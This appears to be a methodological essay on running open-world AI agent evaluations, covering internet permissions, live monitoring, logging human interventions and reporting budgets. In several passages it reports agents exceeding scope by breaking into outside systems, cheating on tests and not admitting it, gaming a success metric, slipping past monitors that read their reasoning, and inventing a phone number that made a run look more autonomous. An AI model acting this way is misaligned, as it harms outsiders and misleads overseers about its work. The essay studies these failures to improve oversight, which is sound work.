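Internet access is the hardest permission to decide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and the default is no internet access. Open-world evaluations often can't follow that default. The App Store run, for example, needs the live internet to reach Apple's review process. For tests that need a connection, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that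 goes out of bounds. AISI now expects its teams to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. One compromise for a task like the App Store run would be to allow only the services it needs, though the test would lose some realism if the agent has to look things up.

Anthropic asks evaluators to name the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a misconfigured environment lets the agent online. In that case, the claim that it has no access would be false, and the agent would have a reason to treat whatever it finds online as part of the simulation. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who tells an agent that it is being tested on a live platform should add that the people and systems it meets are real.

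Instructions alone are not enough, especially if the task is impossible. Anthropic built simulations based on the incidents, including a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In its replication of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation. Anthropic and AISI now both call for checking before the run that the agent can solve the task by permitted means. Anthropic also requires evaluators to test the sandbox for leaks under close human supervision. Both checks belong in the dry run.

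An agent also needs a way to give up. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The lack of such an option risked only a weak paper in the research-paper runs, but it can be dangerous on a live network.

### Live monitoring and stopping rules

In the App Store run, people checked progress daily, mainly to catch silent stalls. Daily checks were reasonable during Apple's review but too infrequent to help during the 45 minutes in which the agent built and submitted the app. Nobody noticed the invented phone number until later. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch for such problems, but they did not use one in this run, so the recommendation is based on what the daily checks missed.

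In AISI's case, the unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and were discovered when a general security system flagged unusual outgoing data. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute for supervising the run. In another AISI study, five models were each tested 475 times, and all five sometimes broke the rules of their tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, the models identified their violations and called them wrong less than half the time. They often wrote no reasoning about the violation either. AISI relied on a model-based monitor and manual review.

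AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that using one frontier agent to monitor another is now typical. What the monitor can see matters a great deal. Anthropic tested several monitors on its past incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. A set of monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its environment was simulated. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the live monitors' success is only modest evidence that they would catch something new.

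Written reasoning may also become less informative. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, even when they would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. A monitor should therefore compare the agent's actions and network traffic with the stated limits and treat its explanations as secondary. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

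The evaluator also has to decide in advance what happens when the monitor raises an alarm. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the monitor alerts a human and ends the exercise if a run goes outside its scope. Anthropic's internal version of the monitor blocks the action before it takes effect.

When an evaluation has hundreds of runs, losing one to a false alarm matters little. In an open-world evaluation, a false alarm could waste a week's work and lose the only result. It makes more sense to block the action and pause the agent until a person has reviewed what happened, and to end the run permanently only if the agent has acted against an outsider or tried to get around its limits. If that person then gives the agent advice, the advice is an intervention and has to be reported.

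Such supervision takes effort. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and could not resume most evaluation work until around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs its tests. A small research team can't match that, and may have to choose a task where the agent could do less damage.

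### Advance notice to affected parties

Kapoor and colleagues shared their results with Apple's product security team four weeks before publishing them. The agent had not harmed Apple, but Apple would need time to prepare for spam from other people's agents.

Telling Apple before the run that an agent would make the app might have changed how reviewers treated it, and their approval would then have been a worse measure of success. Adding one app to their queue without telling them was a small imposition by comparison. An evaluation that needed hours of a volunteer's time would be much harder to justify without consent.

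When an agent has already harmed someone, evaluators can't wait until publication to notify them. AISI informed GitHub, where much of the activity took place, before publishing its report. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had dealt with. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. By then it had managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

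## Recording human interventions

When an agent works for days on a live platform, a person will probably have to step in. An intervention is any human action after the run starts that changes what the agent can do, what it knows or what its task is. Answering the agent's question and restarting its software are both interventions, but checking its progress is not.

Kapoor and colleagues permit interventions so that incidental obstacles don't determine the result. If a crash had ended the App Store run on its third day, they would have learned something about OpenClaw but not whether an agent can get through Apple's review.

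The drawback is that credit for the result becomes unclear. Kirgis and colleagues mention Zochi, a system from the company Intology that produced a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. In one passage they write that people only helped to prepare the manuscript, but in their comparison table people also took part in the internal review and the rebuttal, the written reply to the conference's reviewers. A good rebuttal can get a borderline paper accepted, so it matters which description is right.

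### What to write down

A record of when, why and how people stepped in needs seven entries for each event:

- the time;
- who started it, whether the agent by asking or a person who noticed a problem;
- what had stopped the agent;
- exactly what the person said or did;
- the category of help;
- the reason for choosing that category;
- what the agent did next.

Evaluators will be most tempted to shorten the exact words of an intervention. "Try the credentials you already have" and "the key is in this folder" could both be logged as "helped with credentials", but the second does the agent's work of finding the key. Evaluators also need to record their reason for choosing a category at the time, because once they know that a run has succeeded, they have an incentive to remember a hint as a repair.

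The categories below cover the events in both CRUX evaluations. The last row comes from commercial agents.

| Category | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Creating accounts before the start | Not an intervention, but thorough set-up reduces the number needed later |
| Required approval | Confirming a step that a platform reserves for people | Little evidence about ability, but a real limit on full automation |
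| Infrastructure repair | Restarting a crashed program | Small, if the agent could not have fixed the fault itself |
| Hint | Suggesting where to look | The agent might not have found the answer alone |
| Extra time | Extending a deadline | The result no longer applies to the original limit |
| Request for revision | Asking for clearer writing | A person has supplied a judgment that the agent lacked |
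| Automatic restart | Software resumes the session after a crash | Nobody acts, but the agent may lose its train of work |
| Takeover | A person carries out the step | The step is no longer evidence about the agent |

### Five interventions in the App Store run

Kapoor and colleagues count five interventions and class one as avoidable, meaning that the agent needed help because of its own shortcoming. The table records the interventions as described in their paper and the essay version. It has no column for time because neither includes times, so readers would have to look for them in the released logs.

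| Event | Who started it | What stopped the agent | What people did | Class and reason | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor approval | Not stated | Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | Presumably approved the prompt | Unavoidable: Apple's restriction | Continued |
| Login | The agent | It needed access to the developer account | Presumably logged in | Unavoidable: Apple's restriction | Continued |
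| Crash | Not stated | OpenClaw's background process stopped | Restarted it | Unavoidable: infrastructure | Continued |
| Release | The agent, on the team's instructions | Apple's policy requires human approval | Approved the release | Unavoidable: Apple's policy | The app went live |
| Lost credentials | The agent | It could not find credentials it already had | Suggested reusing them and completing two-factor authentication | Avoidable: the agent's own lapse | Found a stored key and resumed monitoring |

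The paper counts four unavoidable events but lists only three kinds: the crash, the approval before release, and Apple's block on simulated clicks in dialogs such as two-factor authentication. In a footnote to the essay, Kapoor and colleagues add that the agent had to ask the team to log in to the developer account. They probably meant to count this login as the fourth event, but it could also have been one instance of Apple's block, and the fourth event could have been a second two-factor prompt. The login was unavoidable if Apple's block prevented the agent from doing it, but it looks more like the lost credentials if the agent had a password and could have typed it.

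Kapoor and colleagues describe their classification of the crash as a judgment call, and they note that other evaluations rarely explain such decisions. Their classification is reasonable for a claim about the model, since a model can't restart the program that runs it. But they also wanted the result to reflect what an ordinary user of OpenClaw could expect, and that user would have had to restart it too. The crash should count in a claim about the whole agent, meaning the model and its scaffold together.

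It is unclear how much credit the agent deserves for recovering from the loss of its credentials. It lost access while monitoring the review and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the credentials it already had and dealing with the two-factor prompt. The agent briefly searched its memory but did not try to sign in. Instead, it found that a key for App Store Connect, Apple's site for managing apps, was still in the expected hidden location, which was enough to resume monitoring.

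Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a memory management problem and write that the agent recovered on its own once prompted. It did find a route that nobody had suggested. But the hint also told the agent that it had received credentials earlier and that they were worth looking for, and it may have needed only that information. If the evaluators had saved the state of the virtual machine, they could have tested this by restarting the agent several times from just before the hint, replying only "please carry on", and seeing how often it found the key. Anthropic did something similar when it reran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through a run.

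The headline number depends heavily on the counting rule:

| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's own shortcomings, as published | 1 |
| Add the scaffold crash | 2 |
| Add the login, in case the agent could have done it | 3 |
| Every human action during the run | 5 |
| Add one occasion when the agent should have asked for help and did not | 6 |

The right rule for counting interventions depends on the claim. Kapoor and colleagues want to warn app stores about spam, so the approvals that Apple requires are very relevant. A spammer with a thousand apps would have to approve a thousand releases. Approving each one takes only a few clicks, but a better model would not remove that work, and the published count of one intervention excludes it.

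Work done during set-up can also reduce the number of interventions counted. The team spent about eight person-hours before the run configuring the virtual machine, the logging and the accounts. If someone had logged in to the developer account during those hours and the session had stayed open, the total might have been four instead of five, even with the same agent. Evaluators should therefore list set-up work in the same record as interventions, with the hours it took. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these hours matter less for a spammer, who can reuse the set-up for every later app.

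### The invented phone number

The sixth event in the strictest count never appeared as an intervention. When filling in the phone number on Apple's review form, the agent entered one from a range reserved for fictional use instead of asking the team. Apple approved the app anyway. Asking would have added one intervention to the total, so making up a phone number made the run look more autonomous.

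The agent knew that avoidable requests for help would count against it, but that it could hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs without penalty. A missing phone number falls between the two. Under the evaluators' definition, asking for information they had not supplied would hardly be a shortcoming. But the agent could not be sure of that, and asking was the only option that might have counted against it.

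In their paper, Kapoor and colleagues suspect that the agent invented an answer because its instructions warned against needless requests. In the essay, they write that it is hard to say for sure, and that the agent may have invented the answer because it knew it was being evaluated. Changing the instructions could fix the first problem but might not fix the second. Agents also invent facts without such pressure, so the warning may not have been the cause. Filling in a form takes an agent only minutes, so evaluators could test this quickly by giving it a mock form many times, with and without the warning, and comparing how often it invents an answer.

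Timestamps would have helped here too. According to the paper, the agent had asked about credentials "earlier in the run". But the request that Kapoor and colleagues class as avoidable came while the agent was monitoring Apple's review, by which time it must already have filled in the form. They may be referring to the login. The order matters for understanding whether the agent guessed first and asked later, or asked first and then stopped asking.

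Along with the number of interventions, evaluators can report how often the agent guessed, invented or skipped something when it should have asked. They can find many of these cases in the logs. They can also tell the agent in advance that an invented answer will count against it more than a question will. The agent might then ask too often, but evaluators would at least be able to see the excess questions.

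A count also gives every intervention equal weight. Clicking "approve" takes a second, while talking an agent through a design problem may take an afternoon. Recording the minutes people spent would show this difference.

### Interventions in the research-paper runs

Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions. The researchers started all three, whereas in the App Store run the agent asked for at least some of the help.

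| Event | What prompted it | What the researchers did | Category | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold patch | A conflict in OpenClaw's working loop crashed sessions | Made the scaffold reset the session automatically | Infrastructure repair | Continued, with 14 resets in the data-shift run and five in the personas run |
| Extension | The agents had submitted drafts rated a weak reject by their own reviewer | Gave them another 24 hours | Extra time | The personas agent tried a new method, which failed; the data-shift agent submitted a draft that its reviewer still rated a weak reject |
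| Rewrite | The writing was inscrutable | Asked for a more accessible version | Request for revision | Rewrote the papers |

The figure of three human interventions is best read as a count for each run. Both agents received the extension and the request for a rewrite, so the two runs together had five interventions if the patch was a single change, or six if the researchers applied it to each run separately. These totals exclude the 19 automatic resets.

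The 19 resets don't count as human interventions because they happened without anyone's involvement, but they show how automation can lower the count. In the App Store run, OpenClaw crashed once, a person restarted it, and the evaluators recorded one intervention. If the researchers had handled the later crashes the same way, they would have recorded 19 restarts. Instead, they wrote a patch, which counted as one repair. The patch was the better solution, and Kirgis and colleagues report the number of resets. Reporting only the number of human interventions would have made the second evaluation look far more stable than it was.

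The resets may also have affected the research in ways that are hard to judge. Losing context probably hurt, but a fresh start can help an agent that is stuck on a bad idea. Kirgis and colleagues observe that the agents routinely used subagents for other purposes but rarely to restart the work with a clean context. The data-shift agent lost context 14 times and still did not change direction, perhaps because the patch pointed it back to its own project files, which contained its earlier conclusions.

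The request for clearer writing is listed last but deserves attention, because neither agent's own review process had produced a readable paper and a person had to point out that the prose was too hard to follow. Even after the rewrite, the graders gave the papers one and two points out of four for clarity, and Africa described the personas paper as "dense and heavily hedged". The agents' unaided writing would presumably have scored no better. Kirgis and colleagues publish a comparison of the papers before and after the rewrite. Other evaluators should do the same, so that readers can see what the intervention changed.

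The extension differs in that it gave the agents more time but no information about the research. It implied that the researchers were not ready to accept the drafts as final, but the agents' own reviewer had already reported to them that the papers were below the required standard.

### Did the engineering need human help?

In their abstract, Kirgis and colleagues write that the agents "completed all of the engineering without human help". They qualify this in the results section, where they write that the agents got past every environmental barrier except the OpenClaw bug, which the researchers patched, and that the other human interventions were logistical or came after the engineering was finished. Their examples of logistical help include providing credentials and setting up the project's code repository. Neither is in the list of three interventions, perhaps because both were part of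 set-up, but a reader can't be certain without knowing when they happened.

Good evidence supports the narrower claim. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, retrieved reviews of their drafts from the web and email, and produced complete, typeset papers. When four rented machines in the data-shift run kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found and fixed the fault. According to the records, nobody told an agent how to write code, run an experiment or repair one.

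The patch is the only real exception, and it concerned the software that ran the agent, not the research. An agent can hardly repair its own working loop when that loop has just crashed its session. It is fair to say that the agents did the research engineering unaided, but people had to keep the scaffold running. The abstract's wording is too strong for a reader who wants to know whether someone could start such an agent, leave for six days and come back to a finished paper, which was probably not possible with that version of OpenClaw.

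This also affects how to score the collaborators' prediction of a loop of unresolvable errors. Kirgis and colleagues call it too pessimistic, and it did underestimate the agents' ability to fix technical problems. But without the patch, repeated crashes might have stopped the runs, and the prediction would then have looked right for a reason largely unrelated to research ability.

### Guidance, prompts to continue and takeovers

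Human help probably did not decide the outcome of the CRUX evaluations. The App Store agent needed only minor help, and the research agents failed even with help. By contrast, in *Training a Computer*, an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, Claude Code gamed the measure of success when it worked alone and solved the task only with a person's guidance. The transformer it trained with that guidance could carry out multi-step computations that were not in its training data.

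The design is useful because it includes runs both with and without guidance. Most evaluations have only the assisted run, so nobody knows what would have happened without help. With so few attempts in each condition, some of the difference may be luck. The result also doesn't show which part of the guidance mattered. The person could have given a check on honesty, such as "this solution games the metric, try again", or the main idea, such as the network's design. Both would count as guidance, and readers could tell which was given only from the exact words.

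Even a prompt to continue can help an agent. In the PostTrainBench benchmark, agents have a fixed time to improve small language models through further training. According to a leaderboard note quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Such a prompt doesn't explain how to improve the model, but it does let the agent know that stopping was a mistake. Deciding when work is good enough is part of the job, and one of the things the research agents did badly. A score obtained with these prompts shows what GPT-5.5 can do when someone keeps it working. Comparing it with another model's score is fair only if that model received the same treatment or never stopped early.

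Software can also prompt a stopped agent to continue, and this may not appear in the list of interventions. In the later run with GPT-5.6 Sol, Kirgis and colleagues put Codex inside a loop. If the agent stopped with budget left, another copy of the model reviewed its paper, and the loop passed the review back and set the agent working again. This is legitimate scaffold design, but it gives the agent the same help as a person typing "continue", plus a review, so a report should say how often it happened.

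In the most extreme form of intervention, a person does the task. In September 2026 Meta expanded a feature that lets its agent, Muse, phone American businesses to make bookings and similar requests. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reports that Meta was also testing a version in which Muse handed the request to a person in a call centre. It was not clear how often this happened, and one tester learned only after the call that the caller was human.

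According to Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse's phone calls?*, Meta had turned on Muse's phone call feature for half of its employees. A vice president wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, which was higher than the AI's rate. She admitted that failing to tell users clearly "was a miss" and said Meta had rolled the feature back for now.

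This was a product test, and Meta did not present the figure as Muse's own performance. But if an evaluator reported that 95% of calls placed through Muse succeeded, the number would mostly measure the call centre. Part of the problem was that some businesses hung up when they heard an AI. In a test of conversation, this is an incidental obstacle, and a person could reasonably persuade the business to stay on the line and then let Muse speak. But if the test is whether Muse can get an appointment, such refusals are a large part of what should be measured. A human who makes the entire call is doing what either test is meant to measure Muse doing.

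The choice of denominator can hide human work. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* reports that in 2019 about a quarter of calls by Duplex, Google's system for making reservations, started with a live human voice. Of the calls that the AI started, 15% needed a person to intervene. The share of all calls involving a human was therefore about 36% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15). Quoting only the 15% would miss more than half of the calls that involved a human. The AI company Perplexity acknowledged that people gave its shopping agent "occasional support" but did not disclose how often, so no intervention rate can be calculated.

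### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Mathematicians have a similar problem when an AI company announces a proof and nobody outside the company knows how much of the work people did. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs, and proposes a standard way of labelling AI-assisted results, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars.

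Feng and colleagues classify mathematical results on two separate axes. One describes the division of labour as primarily human, a collaboration between human and AI, or essentially autonomous. The other rates mathematical significance from level 0, negligible novelty, to level 4, a landmark breakthrough. Separating the two prevents a company from presenting a trivial result as a major one because an AI found it alone. For example, Aletheia autonomously solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but most of them turned out to be quite elementary. Feng and colleagues rate none of their own results above level 2, publishable research.

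The autonomy label is less informative. One result labelled "essentially autonomous" is a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia produced all of the mathematics without human intervention, but people chose the problem after an earlier model had solved a special case whose answer they already knew. A human also wrote the final paper, because the mathematicians involved believe that only people can take responsibility for one. The label therefore overstates the autonomy of the project as a whole, although it is accurate for the proof.

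One solution is to rate each stage of the work separately. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) does this for AI-assisted results in information theory. In those cases, people formulated or selected the important question, and often turned the AI's discovery into a proof and explained it. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the core contributors to a language model assessed how autonomously AI had worked on different parts of their project. On a scale up to L5, they rated operational tasks such as running experiments at L4 and designing the model's architecture at L2. They conclude that a single level for the whole workflow would be misleading. These ratings are the contributors' own impressions, but the conclusion fits the research-paper runs, where the agents were good at engineering and poor at choosing a direction.

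Another weakness of levels is that they can depend on rules unrelated to the agent's ability. Most of what the agent did in the App Store run fits L4 on the *ZGCM-1* scale, where the AI plans and carries out the work within goals that people have set. But Apple's policy required human approval before release, so the run could be rated L3, where people must approve consequential decisions.

DeepMind's team has since revised *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. The new abstract, reprinted on the website OpenTrain, suggests "human-AI interaction cards for transparency" alongside the levels. The revised version also links to detailed prompts and outputs, so outsiders can check the team's account of who did what.

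For an open-world evaluation, a card containing the full record would be more useful than a level. Levels help readers sort large numbers of results, but an evaluator with one run has room to list everything people did. The App Store run would probably be labeled essentially autonomous with or without the hint about credentials, and readers would not learn about the invented phone number from that label. A card for such a run would also need to include more than the prompts. In mathematics, most of the help is text, but people supervising an agent on a live platform also restart programs, approve dialogs and log in to accounts, and a list of messages would omit those actions.

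## Setting and reporting time and cost budgets

A budget limits the money, tokens, outside computing and clock time that an agent can use. It is part of the test because an agent with a small budget can look much weaker than the same agent with a large one. AISI measures a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimated horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in estimated horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

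The extra tokens give the model more test-time compute, the computing it uses while working on a task rather than during training. A tight limit hurts performance most on long tasks. AISI's rough guide is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. AISI has checked this only on hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot, but open-world evaluations are clearly among the tasks that need the most tokens.

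A time limit can also change whether agents or human experts score higher. METR, a non-profit that tests agents on long tasks, compared the two on machine-learning problems in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report*. The agents, now several generations old, led when both had two hours. The humans were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and with 32 hours they scored twice as much as the best agent.

The demand that evaluators control for cost goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), in which Sayash Kapoor and other Princeton researchers argued that ranking agents by accuracy alone rewards needlessly complex and expensive ones. More spending doesn't always improve performance, and McFadyen and colleagues cite studies in which longer runs made it worse.

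### What to record

For each run, a report needs:

- the limit on tokens, money, outside computing and clock time, and how much of each the agent used;
- the prices that turn tokens into money, with their date;
- which limit ended the run, or a statement that the agent stopped by itself;
- spending by phase;
- the costs outside the run, which are set-up, dry runs, failed attempts, expert grading and log reading.

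Tokens and money both belong on the list because neither can be reliably calculated from the other. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the Cursor browser took about 3 billion tokens and cost $10,000 to $50,000, or about $3 to $17 per million tokens. Providers charge different prices for text a model reads, text it writes and recently read text it can reuse from a cache, so a token count alone leaves the bill very uncertain.

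One solution is to weight tokens by type. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap reusable software, gives each agent 10 hours and 5 million tokens. An output token counts as two new input tokens, and a cached token counts as a tenth of one. An agent that rereads 100,000 cached tokens and writes 1,000 new ones therefore has a raw count of 101,000 but a weighted count of only 12,000. The agent may also call its own model directly from its programs, and those calls count toward the same budget. Otherwise, it could do much of its thinking without using the budget.

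Clock time is just as hard to convert. McFadyen and colleagues wanted to compare their token budgets with the usual limits on two software benchmarks, which evaluators set in hours or turns (one turn is one step of the agent's loop). They had to estimate from their own runs that 3.3 hours on TerminalBench came to about 7.3 million tokens and 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro to about 16 million. A faster model would use more tokens in the same time.

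In their survey of ten open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues describe costs as spanning four orders of magnitude, from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, but these costs are not measured in the same way. Some are bills for model use, two are monthly subscriptions of $20 to $200, and the AI Village's $50,000 is a yearly running cost. Readers can infer little from a subscription price about how much computing a task took. With such different units, the survey could hardly have found a clear relationship between cost and difficulty.

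Some evaluators don't pay the list price. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI donated the credits for the research-paper run with GPT-5.6 Sol. Donated credits are fine as long as the report values them at the public price on a stated date, so readers can work out what the run would cost them.

### The App Store run: $25 of work and ten days of waiting

The App Store run cost about $991 in model use over ten days. Kapoor and colleagues attribute $25 of this (less than 3%) to building and submitting the app, which was the task being evaluated and took 45 minutes. They attribute about $975 to checking whether Apple had made a decision. (The two amounts sum to $1,000 because of rounding.)

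The checks were expensive partly because they ran every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every 30 minutes. In the essay version, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this raised the cost significantly and say they preferred to err on the side of a higher budget.

The cost of each check also fell during the run. Partway through the review, without anyone suggesting it, the agent began handing the checks to subagents that did not carry its whole context, and it kept shorter daily memory files. The running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3 or, at 12 checks an hour, from about $2.92 a check to 25 cents.

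The table below shows the hypothetical cost of ten days of checking at each interval if the price of a check stayed constant.

| Illustration | Every 5 minutes | Every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in ten days | 2,880 | 480 |
| At the run's average, about 34 cents a check | $975 | $163 |
| At the early rate, about $2.92 a check | $8,400 | $1,400 |
| At the later rate, 25 cents a check | $720 | $120 |

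The real saving from a longer interval might be smaller, because cached text can expire between checks and the model then has to process it again at full price.

The figures also give a rough idea of when the agent changed its method. If it paid only these two rates and checked continuously, a total of $975 means about eight hours at $35 an hour and 232 hours at $3 an hour. The agent would have made the change on the first day or so of waiting and saved more than $7,000 over keeping the old method. This is only an estimate, because the crash and the lost credentials interrupted the monitoring. Publishing only the total would have hidden this change, which was one of the most impressive things the agent did.

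Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could have cut the cost by a factor of ten. This is plausible, since checking every 30 minutes at the later rate would have brought the total to about $145. A simple script could also have checked for Apple's decision at almost no cost and started the agent only when something changed. Such a script would have made the set-up less like an ordinary OpenClaw user's, but the five-minute interval had that effect too.

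The right cost figure depends on who will use it. Set-up took eight person-hours and $50. For a developer with one app, those eight hours probably matter most; at an illustrative $50 an hour, they are worth $400, far more than the $25 for the app. A spammer with 1,000 apps would spread the same set-up over all of them, at five cents and about half a minute each. The spammer could also check on all the apps together, and only rarely, which would bring the total closer to $25,000 than to the $991,000 obtained by multiplying the headline figure by 1,000. For a warning about spam, $25 per app is the more important figure, but it assumes that Apple approves each app the first time, and the run gave no information about what a rejection would cost.

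### The research-paper runs: one budget, two different limits

Kirgis and colleagues gave each research agent $3,000 for model use, credits for renting GPUs (the processors used to train and run models), and 120 hours. They later added 24 hours, which counts as an intervention. The researchers who wrote the original papers had estimated how much computing the question would need. The later Codex run had the same money and time.

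| | Personas | Data shift | Data shift in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Share of the $3,000 spent | Just over a third | About 41% | All of it |
| Approximate pace | $7 an hour | $9 an hour | $60 an hour |
| What ended the run | The agent stopped after a last experiment failed | The agent submitted with two hours left | The money ran out after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left |

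The hourly figures are estimates from the published totals. An agent that spread $3,000 evenly over 144 hours would spend about $21 an hour. The two OpenClaw agents spent at less than half that rate, and the Codex agent at nearly three times it. Part of the difference comes from Codex's "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents at once.

The same budget therefore limited spending in one run but barely limited it in the other two. A shortage of model credit cannot explain the failures of the OpenClaw papers, because the agents left more than half of their credit unused. The Codex agent spent most of its time testing hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate solution only after most of the money had gone. The few hundred dollars left for writing covered a couple of drafts. Kirgis and colleagues say that this spending pattern partly explains the agent's underpowered experiments.

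The Codex run shows that a different model and scaffold can produce similar faults. But its budget ran out, so the Codex agent might have done better with $6,000. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers repeated the run with a larger budget, or with a cheaper reasoning setting so that the budget lasted the full six days.

It is also unclear how much of this was the agents' own doing. In the logs, the OpenClaw agents often checked their money, GPU use and remaining time, and the researchers had encouraged them to spend what was left. Even so, one of them declared that it had finished with seven hours left, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing what a person can do in an hour and don't realise that they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The Codex agent, by contrast, was in a loop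 that would eventually spend everything, so how quickly it emptied the account is better evidence of its judgment than the fact that it did.

An evaluator could prevent a repeat by reserving part of the money for each phase, such as exploration, the main experiments and writing, but this would do some of the researcher's planning for the agent. If the evaluation is meant to measure planning, it is better to let the agent fail at it and report spending by phase.

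Kirgis and colleagues report less about outside computing. They chart the agents' GPU use over time, mention hundreds of GPU-hours, and say that the original authors' training runs used far more. But their text gives no dollar limit comparable to the $3,000. Each of the two agents also had one $60 credit for a commercial AI reviewing service, and only one agent used it. A small item like this is worth listing because it shows whether the agent used the help it had.

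### Costs outside the run

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs of the research-paper runs, according to the accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. At the same illustrative $50 an hour, that time would cost at least $5,000, about as much as the $5,250 or so of model credit that the three runs in the table used together. This excludes the days that experts spent on grading and the work of building the scaffold.

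Earlier attempts, such as the research-paper team's pilots and rehearsals, also cost money. The reported cost of a successful attempt should include the cost of the failed attempts before it, or at least appear next to that cost. Otherwise an evaluator could spend $20,000 on adjustments and then report that the successful attempt cost $1,000.

Human time is easiest to overlook when a person works alongside the agent. The reported cost of about $1,100 for vinext, the reimplementation of Next.js, covers only model use. A Cloudflare engineer also worked with the agent for about a week, and the engineer's salary for that time was quite possibly the larger cost.

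It helps to keep two totals. One is the cost of doing the task, which someone else would pay to get the same result. The other is the cost of finding out whether the agent can do it, which includes log reading and expert grading. A company that wants an app should check the finished app, but it does not have to spend a hundred hours reading the agent's logs. Another research team planning a similar evaluation needs the second total. That total grows quickly with repetition, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* warns that repeated runs multiply the cost of already expensive agent evaluations.

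### Progress against spending

Even a complete total does not show whether the last dollars achieved anything. For that, an evaluator can plot progress against spending.

McFadyen and colleagues do this for benchmarks. For each run i, they take the final score sᵢ and the number of tokens κᵢ that the agent had used when it first reached that score. The run counts as zero before κᵢ and as sᵢ afterwards. The curve is the average over N runs:

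S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals one if the run reached its score within t tokens and zero otherwise. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

To decide whether a curve has levelled off, they subtract the score at half the token cap from the score at the full cap and divide by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3. This gives the growth in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth below one point weak, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points.

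This rule is stricter than it looks, because a small gain may only reflect a small increase in budget. On TerminalBench, raising the budget from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the usual range, to 10 million added only 1.3 points on average, but the budget grew by less than half. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, and all six models were still improving at the cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the usual maximum added just 0.3 points. AISI's larger gain of about 25% on software tasks was measured from a lower starting point of 1 million tokens. Any report of a gain from extra compute must therefore state the smaller budget.

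Gains were larger on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where the average score rose by about 12 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The gain varied widely between models, and McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems.

A single open-world run gives no average, but evaluators can report the agent's progress through milestones. AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps, so evaluators can record how many an agent has completed after each million tokens, even if it never finishes. Kapoor and colleagues recommend measuring partial progress in this way where possible. In the App Store run, the agent spent $25 on everything up to submission and the rest of the money on waiting. In the data-shift run, AI reviewers gave the paper a "weak reject" in all ten rounds of review and revision. The ratings did not improve as spending rose, which supports the view of Kirgis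 and colleagues that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central faults. However, this evidence depends on the reviewers' reliability and covers only the approach that the agent had settled on. An agent that started again with a new idea might have made better use of the same money.

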